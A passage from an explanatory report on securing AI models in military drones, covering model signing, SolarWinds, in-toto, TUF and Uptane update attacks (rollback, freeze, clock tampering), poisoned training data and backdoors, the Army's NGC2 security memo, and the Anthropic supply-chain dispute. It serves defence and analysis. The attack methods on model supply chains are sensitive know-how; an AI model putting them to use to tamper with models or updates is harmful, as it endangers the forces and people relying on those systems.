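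NVIDIA signs models just before publication, and Kaggle's prototype signs them on upload. Both differ from Google's recommended timing. A signature made at either point protects the model from later tampering, but it doesn't cover anything that happened between the end of training and signing, when files may sit on shared storage for weeks.

The larger weakness is on the receiving side. Nguyen and colleagues analysed how open-source programs load flagged models, using 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. They found no provenance checks in the recurring patterns, and developers often bypassed safety settings. Defence companies may be more careful, but nobody has published a comparable study of them. The program that loads the model and the drone that installs it should both refuse anything without a valid signature, so that the drone maker does not have to rely on each developer's diligence.

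### SolarWinds

Ordinary software has the same limit, as many organisations learned in 2020. SolarWinds, an American company, makes Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. Intruders entered the company's systems in 2019, and early in 2020 they put malware on the server that turned Orion's source code into the finished product. When a build started, the malware replaced one source file with an altered version and then restored the original, so a programmer who examined the stored source code would have found nothing wrong.

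SolarWinds then signed the finished update with its genuine certificate and published it. Customers' computers checked the signature, correctly found that it was valid, and installed the update. The intruders now had a backdoor in each customer's network. (In ordinary software a backdoor is a hidden way in, not a response to a trigger.)

The affected versions came out between March and June 2020. SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it believed fewer than 18,000 customers had installed one. The intruders used the backdoor against only a small share of them. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, a White House security official, put the number at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network, so the signed updates had been circulating for about nine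 months. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The known victims were office and government networks, and no public account describes an effect on a weapon.

SolarWinds needed a way to detect that the finished program did not match its source code, which a stronger signature would not have provided. The company has since begun building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results, so an intruder would have to alter all of them in the same way to go unnoticed.

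This remedy is much harder to apply to a model. Training usually involves random choices, and processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Two untampered training runs on the same data can therefore produce different weights and different hashes. Developers can make a run repeatable on identical hardware, but this slows training. The slowdown may be acceptable for a small target recogniser, since a second, independent run could then expose tampering with the training server, though not poisoned images.

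### Signed records of each step

The more general remedy is to sign a record of every step that produced the file, as well as the file itself. In-toto, a system developed at New York University, does this for software. The project's owner first signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record with the hashes of every input and output. At the end, a checker confirms that the right party signed each record and that the output of one step is the input of the next.

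For the recogniser above, the labelling team's record would list raw footage as the input and a labelled dataset with the hash 9b3c11 as the output. The training server's record would list 9b3c11 and the hashes of the starting model and training code as inputs, and weights with the hash 7c1e40 as the output. If someone altered the dataset between the two steps, the training server would record a different dataset hash, such as d40a75. The checker would find no signed record with d40a75 as its output and would reject the model, even though the developer's signature on the weights was valid.

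This detects poisoning at points 3 and 4 in the DARPA diagram, where an attacker corrupts the data on its way to the database or inside it, provided that someone hashed the data before the attack. Like any provenance record, it does not detect a decoy placed in front of the camera or labels that a labeller deliberately falsified, though it would help investigators trace the affected models later.

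SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a related OpenSSF framework that grades how far a buyer can trust the record of a build. The first level requires only that a record exist, and the second requires the build service to sign it. The third requires a hardened service that keeps the signing key out of reach of the people and programs involved in a build. This level matters because intruders who control a build server, as in the SolarWinds attack, can make it sign false records as well as false programs, so the record has to come from a system outside their control.

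Work to extend these methods to AI is unfinished. When Maruseac announced the first stable version of the model-signing software, the stated plan was to sign datasets next, and then other material connected with a model. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing with Python, proposed combining model signing with SLSA and with model cards, the documents that describe a model's purpose and limits. Users could then look up which datasets a model was trained on, or which models were trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned. Sharif has proposed a signed chain from the training data to each output of the finished model. The proposal has no official standing and is one person's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Sharif makes the fair point that bills of materials describe where a model came from but give the reader no cryptographic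 way to check.

Hashing the data takes little computing time. Five million video frames of 200 kilobytes each take up a terabyte, which a computer hashing a gigabyte per second would get through in about 17 minutes. Managing the keys and records takes much more work. Every labelling firm, training platform and module maker needs its own keys and a person responsible for them. Each round of a rapid retraining cycle produces new records, and an honest mistake, such as an engineer renaming a folder by hand, can break the chain of records and delay an urgent update. Commanders will want a way to override the check in an emergency, and they should probably have one. But an attacker may try to create the emergency, so an override should need a second person's approval and leave a record.

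The records may also be secret, because a list of which unit filmed what, where and when would be valuable to an enemy who captured a drone. The records can stay on a protected network, where the ministry checks them before it signs the finished model. The drone then needs only that final signature, though this depends on the ministry having checked the records.

Finally, the chain of signed records goes back only to the first participant who kept them. A drone maker that builds on an open-source vision model can record exactly which file it downloaded, but it usually has no signed account of the images that strangers used to train the model. The maker could train its own starting model on data it controls, but this would be expensive and might produce worse results. Most small firms will accept the gap, and they would do well to spend some of the money they save on testing the downloaded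 model before they build on it.

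## Secure updates for platforms that are often offline

A model's digital signature stays valid even after the developer finds a fault in the model and replaces it. An enemy who copies the faulty model from a captured drone could try to install it on other drones months later, and it would pass the signature check. Drones that spend weeks in storage or without a network connection are especially exposed because they have no record of the replacement.

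The Update Framework (TUF) is a public design for protecting software updates against this and against the theft of signing keys. Work on it began in 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software. Uptane adapts TUF to ground vehicles. Its standard mentions military ground vehicles and autonomous aircraft only as possible uses, so it is not evidence that any armed force has adopted the design.

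### Why one signing key is not enough

If a thief steals the only signing key that a drone trusts, the owner cannot rely on a signed message to cancel it, because the thief can sign messages too. If the owner loses the key, nobody can issue updates.

TUF lets the owner require several signatures. Suppose five officials each hold one key and a drone needs signatures from any three. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least three is about 0.12 percent. The owner can also lose two keys and still sign. The thefts will not be independent if all five keys are in the same building, so the officials should store the keys in separate places.

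Uptane gives the example of five signatures out of eight for the most important keys, and three out of four for approving software. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, documentation from the software company Foundries.io, describes requiring two signatures for devices in normal use and one for test devices. The lower requirement for test devices lets developers work quickly without weakening the protection on devices in normal use.

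The program that counts signatures has to count each key only once, or a thief with one key could meet the threshold by signing three times. A threshold also adds very little security if all the officials sign whatever the build server gives them. Uptane's standard explicitly excludes attacks on the build system and malware inside a trusted package, leaving them to other tools such as in-toto.

### The four roles in TUF

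TUF divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | Where the keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline |
| Targets | The size and hash of each file that a device may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot | Online |

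An offline key is one that the update server cannot reach, such as a key in a hardware module locked in a safe. The timestamp key must be online because an automatic process uses it very often. According to The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*, the timestamp file expires quickly so that a device soon detects if someone is withholding newer files.

When a drone makes contact, it looks for a newer root file and then downloads the timestamp file. If there is a new snapshot, the drone downloads that, then the targets file, and finally the model. It checks the signatures, version number and expiry date of each signed file, and compares the model's hash with the one in the targets file.

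The snapshot prevents an attacker from combining files from different dates, such as a new model with an old autopilot that misreads its output. The targets role can also delegate part of its authority so that, for example, the recognition module's maker signs only models and the autopilot's maker signs only autopilot software. An attacker who stole one company's keys could not then sign the other's files.

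### Recovery after a key is stolen

If an attacker steals one of five root keys, the other holders can sign a new root file that leaves out the stolen key. A drone accepts the new file only if it has enough signatures from the old list of keys and enough from the new list. The server keeps all the old root files, so a drone that has missed three changes can download the three files in order and check each against the one before. This works even if the drone's root file has expired, because only the newest file has to be unexpired.

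Stealing a timestamp key is less serious, because the thief cannot use it to approve a false model. The thief can still hide a release from the drones by putting a new date on an old snapshot. The thief can also carry out a fast-forward attack, raising the version numbers so high that every later release looks out of date. The owner recovers by replacing the key in a new root file, and drones that receive this file delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files.

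A drone still offline gets none of these benefits. An attacker who reaches it first can withhold the new root file, and the drone will keep trusting the stolen key until its old root file expires. This could take up to a year under the lifetime Uptane suggests for root files. A shorter lifetime would reduce the danger, but the key holders would have to sign new root files more often, which may be difficult in wartime.

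If the thief gets three of the five root keys, the owner has to replace them through another channel. The Update Framework advises assuming that the thief has already installed malware, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible. Uptane recommends updating vehicles by hand, for instance at a dealership, even after some lesser thefts. That is sensible for cars, but recalling drones from an entire front could take weeks.

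### Uptane's image repository and director

An Uptane vehicle relies on two servers. The image repository holds approved software, which people sign with offline keys. The director is an automated service that keeps a record of what each vehicle has installed, chooses its software, and signs the choice with an online key. The vehicle's main computer installs a file only if signed metadata from both servers lists the same size and hash for it.

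For a fleet of AI-enabled drones, the image repository could hold the models a ministry has tested, and the director could assign one of them to each aircraft. An intruder who took over the director could not install a model of their own, because it would not be in the image repository. They could still assign a model for daylight cameras to a drone with a thermal camera. Uptane therefore recommends that the signed list of approved software also identify the hardware each file fits.

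Stealing the image repository's keys is more dangerous. The attacker still needs the director to assign the false model, but the director's operators might mistake it for an ordinary release and add it to their own catalogue.

Some of the smaller processors in a vehicle check only the director's signature, because they are too slow to do more. Uptane permits this, but an attacker with the director's key and access to the vehicle's internal network could install malicious software on these processors. They also have no fully secure way to cancel a stolen key. The computer that runs a target recogniser is probably powerful enough for the full check, and a buyer should insist on it.

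An army could also run its own director. Uptane, which names the military as a possible fleet manager, describes two arrangements. In one, the army's director acts alone, though the manufacturer still signs the approved software. In the other, the manufacturer's director must also agree to each update. Requiring agreement protects the fleet if an intruder takes over one director, but a slow answer from the manufacturer could delay an urgent update, so an army at war would probably want to decide alone.

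### A drone returns after 60 days

Suppose a drone loses contact on day 0 with release 14 of its target recogniser on board. Release 16 comes out on day 20, but it misses vehicles under a new type of camouflage net, and the developer replaces it on day 30. When the drone reconnects on day 60, release 19 is current. An attacker controls the link and has copies of the old releases with their genuine signatures.

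The attacker first offers release 11. The signed files that come with it have lower version numbers than those stored on the drone, so the drone rejects them. TUF uses this check to protect against rollback attacks, in which an attacker makes a device install an old version that is validly signed but has known flaws.

An attacker who has taken over the director could get around this check by signing a new file that has a high version number but lists the old model. Uptane therefore recommends a separate release counter for each image. The counter also appears in the image repository's files, which the attacker cannot sign. The drone would reject the old model because its counter is 11, lower than the 14 the drone already has.

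Programmers can get even this comparison wrong. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in early versions of a TUF program written in Go that let a remote attacker make devices install older software. The notice concerns ordinary software, not weapons. A drone maker could test for the same mistake before delivery by sending its drones an old release.

Release 16 is harder to stop because it is newer than release 14, so the drone's version checks allow it. Only the expiry date can show that it is out of date. If each timestamp file lasts one day, the last one for release 16 expired on day 31, and a drone with the correct date will reject it on day 60. An attacker with the director's keys could put a new date on the director's files, so the developer should also remove release 16 from the image repository as soon as someone finds the fault.

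The attacker may instead keep the drone on release 14 by sending it the timestamp file it already has, which is called a freeze attack. Under TUF's specification as of 2024, a device that received a timestamp with the same version number as its stored one ended the update without an error, before checking the expiry date. A drone maker would be wise to have the drone also check whether the stored file has expired, and warn the crew if it has.

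### Why expiry dates need a trusted clock

A drone can check an expiry date only if its clock is right. The clock may stop when someone removes the battery, and Uptane advises against setting it from civilian GPS because attackers often forge the signals.

If an attacker can set the returning drone's clock to day 25, release 16 will look current. Uptane limits this attack by having vehicles reject any time earlier than the last one they verified, but this drone last verified the time on day 0, so it would accept day 25. The attacker could also set the clock several years ahead, so that every genuine file looks expired and the drone rejects all updates. The drone would also reject the correct time, because it is earlier than the false one. Uptane remedies this by replacing the time source's key in a new root file, after which the drone resets its clock.

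A ground station could give the drone the time in a signed message. To prevent an attacker from replaying an old message, the drone would first send a random number that the station must include in its signed reply. The station's clock would then need protection, but stations are fewer than drones and easier to keep connected.

### When expiry dates are too strict

Short expiry dates can also block genuine updates. Uptane suggests that most of the director's files expire after about a day. If a soldier takes three days to carry release 19 on a memory card to a position without a network, the drones there will reject it.

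Toradex's *Offline Signing Keys*, documentation for an Uptane-based update service, suggests long expiry times for updates that people install offline, and perhaps 30 days if all updates arrive over the air. But a longer expiry time gives an attacker more time to supply an old model that has since been replaced. If timestamp files lasted 90 days, the last one for release 16 would be valid until day 120, and the returning drone would install that release.

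An army could make update files sent over the network expire within days, and let those on memory cards last longer but work only on the drones of a named unit. A lost card would then be a smaller risk, though somebody would have to keep track of the cards.

An expired file should prevent a drone from installing new software, but not from using the software it already has. In TUF, a failed check ends the update and leaves the installed version in place. If a drone maker instead disabled the model when its files expired, an enemy could ground the drone by jamming its link for long enough.

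The IETF's SUIT standards (Software Updates for Internet of Things) deal with similar problems on devices with very small processors. The device receives a signed manifest that contains a sequence number, the software's hash, the type of device the software is for, and installation instructions. A single manifest is easy to carry on a memory card along with the software.

The IETF's 2022 description of what these manifests should contain covers the release 16 problem, in which a device that has long been offline receives software newer than its own but older than the latest version. One suggested defence is to show the user the expiry date and ask for confirmation. This could work well for a drone crew, who will usually know the date even if the drone has no reliable clock. It would not help against a crew member working for the enemy.

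### Secure boot and checks before loading

A drone that checks files only during installation is vulnerable to anyone who can change its storage afterwards. Secure boot protects the software that starts the drone's computer. The processor first runs a small program that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip. That program uses a public key held in the hardware to check the signature on the next program, and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each program then checks the one after it, until the operating system is running.

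Nobody should be able to replace this public key, because an attacker who substituted their own could sign all the software that follows.

Secure boot may not cover the model, because the recognition program usually opens it after startup as an ordinary data file. The program should therefore check the model's hash against a signed list each time before it loads the weights. At 200 megabytes per second, hashing a 100-megabyte model takes half a second, which is a small delay before a flight.

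The drone also needs to keep its version numbers in protected storage. Otherwise an attacker with access to the aircraft could reset them to zero and install release 11 after all.

NIST's 2018 guidelines on firmware security cover protecting a computer from unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur and recovering from them. According to AMI, a firmware company, a computer can count as "protected" under these guidelines without being able to recover fully, but it has to meet all of them to count as "resilient". Recovery matters on a battlefield because a drone that detects altered firmware and refuses to start is safe from misuse, but its crew cannot operate it.

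The guidelines apply to firmware and critical data. A drone maker that wants the same protection for a target recogniser would have to treat the model as critical data and include it in the recovery copy.

### Recovery from a bad update

A faulty update can put a whole fleet out of action even without an attacker. Uptane recommends backing up the working software before installing a new version, and installing only in safe conditions, such as when the vehicle is parked. A drone with enough storage can install the new version alongside the old one, restart, test it, and return to the old version if the test fails. For a small recogniser, this may need only about 100 megabytes of extra storage.

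The test has to check the model's detections as well as confirm that the program starts, because a model can load correctly and still miss every tank. The drone could run the model on 50 stored images and compare the results with the correct answers. That would reveal a gross failure, such as a model prepared for the wrong camera, but would be very unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

Keeping an old version can conflict with protection against rollback. If the drone raises its minimum version to 19 as soon as it installs release 19, it can no longer return to release 14 when the test fails. It should therefore raise the minimum only after the new model has passed.

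Some faults appear only after a week of use. The developer can then reissue the old weights as release 20, which every drone will accept. Uptane requires offline keys for this, so people have to be available to sign. This is inconvenient, but it prevents an intruder who controls only the director from reissuing old weights.

Uptane also allows several versions to share a release counter if the owner considers them interchangeable. An army could use this to switch between summer and winter models without new signatures, and raise the counter only when it needs to block an older version. It would have to be confident that none of the interchangeable models had a serious flaw, because an intruder who controlled the director could switch between them too.

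Testing each release on a few aircraft before sending it to the rest would limit the damage from mistakes. Uptane recommends reserving some vehicles for this purpose.

### When the enemy captures a drone

The Uptane standard does not cover physical attacks, such as removing a vehicle's computer and tampering with it. This gap matters much more for drones than for cars, because an enemy who captures a drone can examine it in a laboratory for months. Designers should assume that the enemy will eventually read everything stored on a captured drone, and try to ensure that this does not endanger other drones.

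Drones should therefore not carry the keys that sign updates, but each drone needs its own secret key to sign reports about its installed software and, in some designs, to decrypt updates. Uptane requires each vehicle computer to have its own identity key, but allows several to share a key for decrypting updates. Sharing a decryption key would be unwise for a weapon, because an enemy who captured one drone could read updates meant for the others.

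Uptane also lets a vehicle and the director's systems share a secret key, which makes checks faster on slow processors. But if attackers break into the server that holds these keys, the owner may have to replace them on every vehicle. An army can avoid this by giving each drone a key pair and storing only the public half on the server.

The drone can keep its secret key in a security chip, and some chips erase their keys when they detect tampering. This makes the key harder to extract, although a well-equipped laboratory may still succeed. An enemy who captures a working drone may not need to extract the key, because the drone can still sign messages.

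Crews need a quick way to report a lost drone, so that the director stops sending it updates and the training platform stops accepting its recordings. Otherwise the enemy could film a staged scene with the captured drone and send the footage to the developers with a valid signature.

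## The US Army's security review of its battlefield command network

In September 2025 a US Army official concluded in a memo that the Army did not know who was using an early version of its new command network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), or what each user was allowed to do there. An army needs this information to cut off a captured drone. Journalists obtained the memo within about a month. It concerns ordinary software, and nobody has reported an attack that used the flaws. They matter for AI-enabled weapons because the Army plans to move AI models and targeting data through this network.

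### What NGC2 does and who builds it

NGC2 is a command network, not a weapon. It gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield and passes information to the units that act on it, including artillery. Anduril, the drone and software company that leads the work, says soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions with the system in an exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado.

In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril's team $99.6 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division over 11 months, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* names Palantir, Microsoft and four other companies as partners. Lockheed Martin developed a parallel system for the 25th Infantry Division.

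The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes four layers in *Army Modernization* (2026).

| Layer | What it does | Funds requested for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Gives users maps, planning aids and other command tools | $215 million |
| Data | Supplies all the applications with common data, partly through AI services | $140 million |
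| Infrastructure | Provides storage and computing, with or without a cloud connection | $1,211 million |
| Transport | Moves information by radio and satellite | $1,742 million |

The data layer accounts for only about 4 percent of the money, but the applications depend on it. If a model finds a vehicle in drone video, it can publish the location to the data layer, where a mapping application and an artillery application both pick it up. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Linking each pair of 40 applications directly would take 780 connections, while linking each application to a common layer takes 40.

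This arrangement also helps an attacker, because an altered model could put false detections into the data layer, and every application that reads them might treat them as real. The risk to weapons depends on how many the Army connects to NGC2. In the main test of July 2026, soldiers also used new drones that were not yet linked to it.

### The memo of 5 September 2025

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo seven weeks after the Army announced Anduril's award. Chiulli was also the prototype's authorising official, the person who decides whether a system's security risk is acceptable. The trade publication Breaking Defense first reported the memo in Pomerleau's article *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Reuters also saw the memo, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and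 Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* describes its findings more fully.

Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, so an intruder who stole a clerk's password would have gained as much access as one who stole a general's. Pooling data makes this worse because the older, separate systems limited what one stolen account could reach.

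The platform also kept no log of what users did. After a break-in, investigators would have found it very hard to work out what the intruder had read or changed. The lack of a log could also affect training data, because developers would not know which recordings a user had altered. The published parts of the memo discuss the misuse of classified information but do not mention training data.

Finally, the platform hosted applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Adding these numbers together would be misleading because the 25 had already been graded, while the longer lists may have included false alarms and flaws that no attacker could reach. The longer lists show how much work remained, but only roughly how exposed the platform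 was. Still, because every account could open everything, one serious flaw in one application might have been enough to expose the whole platform.

Chiulli wrote that the Army "cannot verify that the software itself is secure". This describes a lack of evidence that the software was sound, not a discovery of tampering. Digital signatures would have supplied only part of that evidence, since the vendor would have signed software that contained the 25 flaws.

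The memo concluded that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk" because of how likely an adversary was to gain lasting, undetectable access. It also described a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

### How the companies and the Army replied

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, accused the leakers of bad faith. He said in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) that the team had turned on existing features of Anduril's Lattice software that the initial prototype did not use. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

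Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said that the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities. According to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, he added that the Army had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work. Particle.news only summarises other outlets' reporting, so this detail is weakly supported.

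These replies mostly do not contradict the memo. Luckey's explanation is plausible for access control and logging, which a mature product may well offer as settings. It does not explain the flaws in third-party applications, because no setting in Lattice can fix another company's code. Palantir's statement covers only its own part of the system, while the memo covered the whole platform and its applications.

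The fact that this was an early version only partly excuses its flaws. The Pentagon requires cybersecurity testing of prototypes meant for its networks, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*. Anduril also boasted that the prototype worked in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award, which would be roughly a week after the memo. The Army therefore either fixed the main flaws very quickly or ran the test with some of them unfixed.

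Two news organisations obtained the memo independently, and neither the Army nor the companies disputed that it was genuine. The evidence for the repairs comes only from the Army and the companies. GAO examined NGC2's schedule and costs in August 2026 but did not assess the memo. It noted that the Army's test command had left a review of system vulnerabilities to tests after February 2026. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who reports to Congress on whether weapons work in realistic conditions, did not give NGC2 a separate chapter in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

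The Army has good reason not to publish a list of remaining flaws, but it could let an outside body test the platform and state publicly whether access control and logging now work. An attacker would learn very little from that statement.

### From prototype to wider use

By the summer of 2026, Army officials described checks that address the memo's findings fairly directly. They told Axios that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the platform, and that security teams continue to scan it once it is in use. The Army has turned away vendors that could not meet its requirements. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks, has run assessments alongside the NGC2 tests over the past year and passed its findings to the developers.

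During one recent test, monitoring tools noticed unusual behaviour in an application and quarantined it automatically while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Nobody has published the result. If the account is accurate, the Army can now see at least some of what happens on the platform, which Chiulli wrote that it could not do in 2025. It also suggests that an application can pass the entry checks and still behave suspiciously later. Automatic quarantine has a cost, though. An attacker who learned how to trigger it might be able to take a useful application away from a unit in the middle of a battle, so crews need a fallback. (Some soldiers in the July test kept whiteboard maps, because they were still learning to use their tablets.)

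The officials described no checks specific to AI models, and a code scan cannot find a backdoor in a model's weights. To check models, the Army would also need records of the training data, a trusted test set and perhaps the backdoor detectors that TrojAI tested, although these detectors have limits.

In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for all units. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that data, applications and AI models will pass through Lattice, which will work with Palantir's Foundry software. Lockheed Martin will help install Anduril's layer in the 25th Infantry Division and adapt applications to the division's needs.

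The Army then awarded Anduril a contract in October worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The first $162.8 million will pay to extend the data layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific. III Armored Corps in Texas has begun to receive the transport and infrastructure layers, but not yet the data and application layers (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*).

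A single data layer lets the Army examine one product closely and repair a flaw once for everyone, but an undiscovered flaw could affect every unit that uses the layer. Anduril itself argues that no one company should control the whole system, and that a common layer makes it easier to bring in other companies. In the Pacific, where units may be thousands of miles apart with unreliable connections, some will probably run old versions for a while after a repair is ready.

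### Authority to operate

A US military system normally needs an authority to operate before it goes into use. This is a defence official's formal decision that the system's security risk is acceptable. The developer describes the system and its protections, assessors test them, and the official weighs the remaining risk. The official can then approve the system, approve it with conditions, or refuse. An approval commonly lasts up to three years.

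This arrangement works poorly for software that is updated often. An Anduril manager described three-week development cycles for NGC2, which would mean 52 rounds of changes over three years. The software in use at the end might have little in common with what the assessors examined.

Under a continuous authority to operate, the official approves the way a team builds, tests and monitors its software. The team can then release new versions without separate approval for each one, as long as the tests and monitoring show that the risk stays within agreed limits. Otherwise, the official can withdraw the approval. Public accounts do not state which form of authority NGC2 now has.

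Supporters of faster approval point out that delay is a security risk. If a vendor repairs a flaw in three days and approval takes 90, the flaw stays open for 93 days. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, told reporters that building the whole system first and taking it apart for security scans afterwards "would take forever". In DVIDS's *Army leaders*, Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, called moving too slowly the biggest risk to national defence. He was talking about military technology in general, so his remark is little help in deciding how thoroughly the Army should check each release.

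Critics worry that faster approval leaves too little room for checks. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* calls for a balance between speed and caution, and warns that industry leaders are taking a larger part in testing and overseeing technology in which they have a financial stake. Continuous approval relies on a steady supply of test results. If those results come mainly from the vendor's own tools, the official may be approving a system based on the vendor's assessment of its own work. Faster approval can also speed the delivery of a malicious update, and would have spread the altered SolarWinds release sooner.

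Fast approval helps the Army fix known flaws sooner, while slow review gives people a better chance of noticing unknown problems. The Army could get much of both benefits by approving small repairs quickly and requiring someone outside the development team to approve new applications, new models and any change to access permissions. It could also send each release to one battalion before the rest.

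Continuous approval depends on logs and access controls, because without them the official has little to monitor. The September 2025 prototype lacked both, so it was a poor candidate for continuous approval, no matter how quickly the team could write software. If the controls that officials described in 2026 work as claimed, the case for continuous approval is now much stronger.

### Do other weapons have the same problems?

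The flaws described in the memo are common in American military systems. In 2018 GAO reported that testers of weapons under development routinely found vulnerabilities that could endanger a mission. Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018) summarises GAO's finding that the Pentagon had only recently made the security of weapons a priority, despite decades of warnings. Testers had used fairly simple tools to take control of systems, largely unnoticed. Some programme officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed test results as unrealistic. At the time the Pentagon planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on major weapons, according to HSToday's *Defense Dept. Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon-Systems Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*.

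The closest comparison is WIN-T, the older Army network that NGC2 is replacing. When Carrier Management (2016) reported major vulnerabilities in WIN-T's second version, 11 of the Army's 32 combat brigades had it and the Pentagon had approved full production. Chiulli found NGC2's flaws in a prototype for one division. This supports Garciga's view that the review worked as intended, since flaws are much cheaper to fix in a prototype, as DOT&E also notes.

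More recent evidence is patchy. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E reported that red teams, which carry out authorised attacks to find a system's weaknesses, had critically disrupted missions during exercises with relatively simple cyberattacks by radio. In its latest entry on the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a group of systems for US Cyber Command, the office states that testers had collected too little data to judge whether its missions could continue under cyberattack. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) concentrates on late deliveries and immature technology, which explains some of the pressure to move faster.

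In June 2026, GAO also found that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited how deeply and widely the Pentagon's DOT&E could oversee weapons. Some DOT&E staff feared that the armed services might use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid certain tests. The Army is buying some of NGC2's equipment this way. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that GAO described a risk and did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault.

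Testing rules are somewhat better for NGC2's software, which the Army buys through a separate route. In another report, GAO found that the rules for that route include some good practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly, that the rules for the middle tier largely lack. However, early testing by the Army and its vendors cannot fully replace an outside test of the finished system.

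Even a thorough test is of limited use if the people who depend on the system do not learn the results. David McKeown, a senior Pentagon cybersecurity official, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the department studied weapons' vulnerabilities but did not do a good job of telling the troops about them. A commander who receives NGC2 should at least know which applications still have serious flaws, so the unit can switch them off or double-check any targets from them.

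## When the supplier can change the software: the Anthropic dispute and the F-35

A unit can switch off an application it distrusts, but an armed force may have no quick replacement for a model or an aircraft whose supplier stops cooperating. In 2026 the US government argued in court that the AI company Anthropic might disable or alter its model, Claude, during military operations. A year earlier, European politicians had asked whether the United States could ground the F-35 fighters it had sold to their countries. There is no public evidence that either supplier did so. Claude is a language model that defence agencies use for work such as intelligence analysis, and the F-35 is a crewed fighter, so neither is an AI-enabled weapon in the sense used here. But a ministry that buys a target recogniser from a private firm will depend on its supplier in much the same way.

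### What gives a supplier control

A supplier's power over a delivered model depends mainly on who operates the computer it runs on, who holds the weights, who approves updates, and whether the model needs a connection to keep working. The table shows four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Can the supplier change the model in use? | Can the supplier stop it? | What happens if the supplier walks away? |
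|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier runs the model on its own servers | Yes, and the customer may not notice | Yes, at once | The service ends |
| The customer runs it, but it needs a licence check over the network | Not through the licence check alone | Yes, by refusing the licence | It stops when the licence runs out |
| The customer runs it, and updates install automatically | Yes, with the next update | Yes, with the next update | It keeps working but goes out of date |
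| The customer runs it on a closed network and approves every update | No | No | It keeps working but goes out of date |

The answers in the last row assume that the supplier did not hide anything in the product before delivery, such as a backdoor or code that stops the program on a chosen date.

Customers often rent computers from a cloud company, which gives that company some of the supplier's power. The company can switch off those computers no matter who made the model, so a ministry that has blocked the developer's access still has to check what its cloud contract allows the company to do.

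### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The dispute began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early March 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) notes that the government normally reserves this label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries.

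Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes the government's lawyers telling the court that Anthropic could try to disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during a military operation if it felt that someone was crossing its "red lines". In an April filing covered by Axios' *Anthropic*, the company replied that once the Pentagon had deployed the model, Anthropic could not see the model, had no technical means of controlling it and had no "kill switch".

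The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public description of the arrangement. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Once Anthropic hands the model to the department or a main contractor, it has no further part in the deployment. It cannot log in, change the weights, shut the model down or read what users type. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. This arrangement fits the last row of the table, or comes close.

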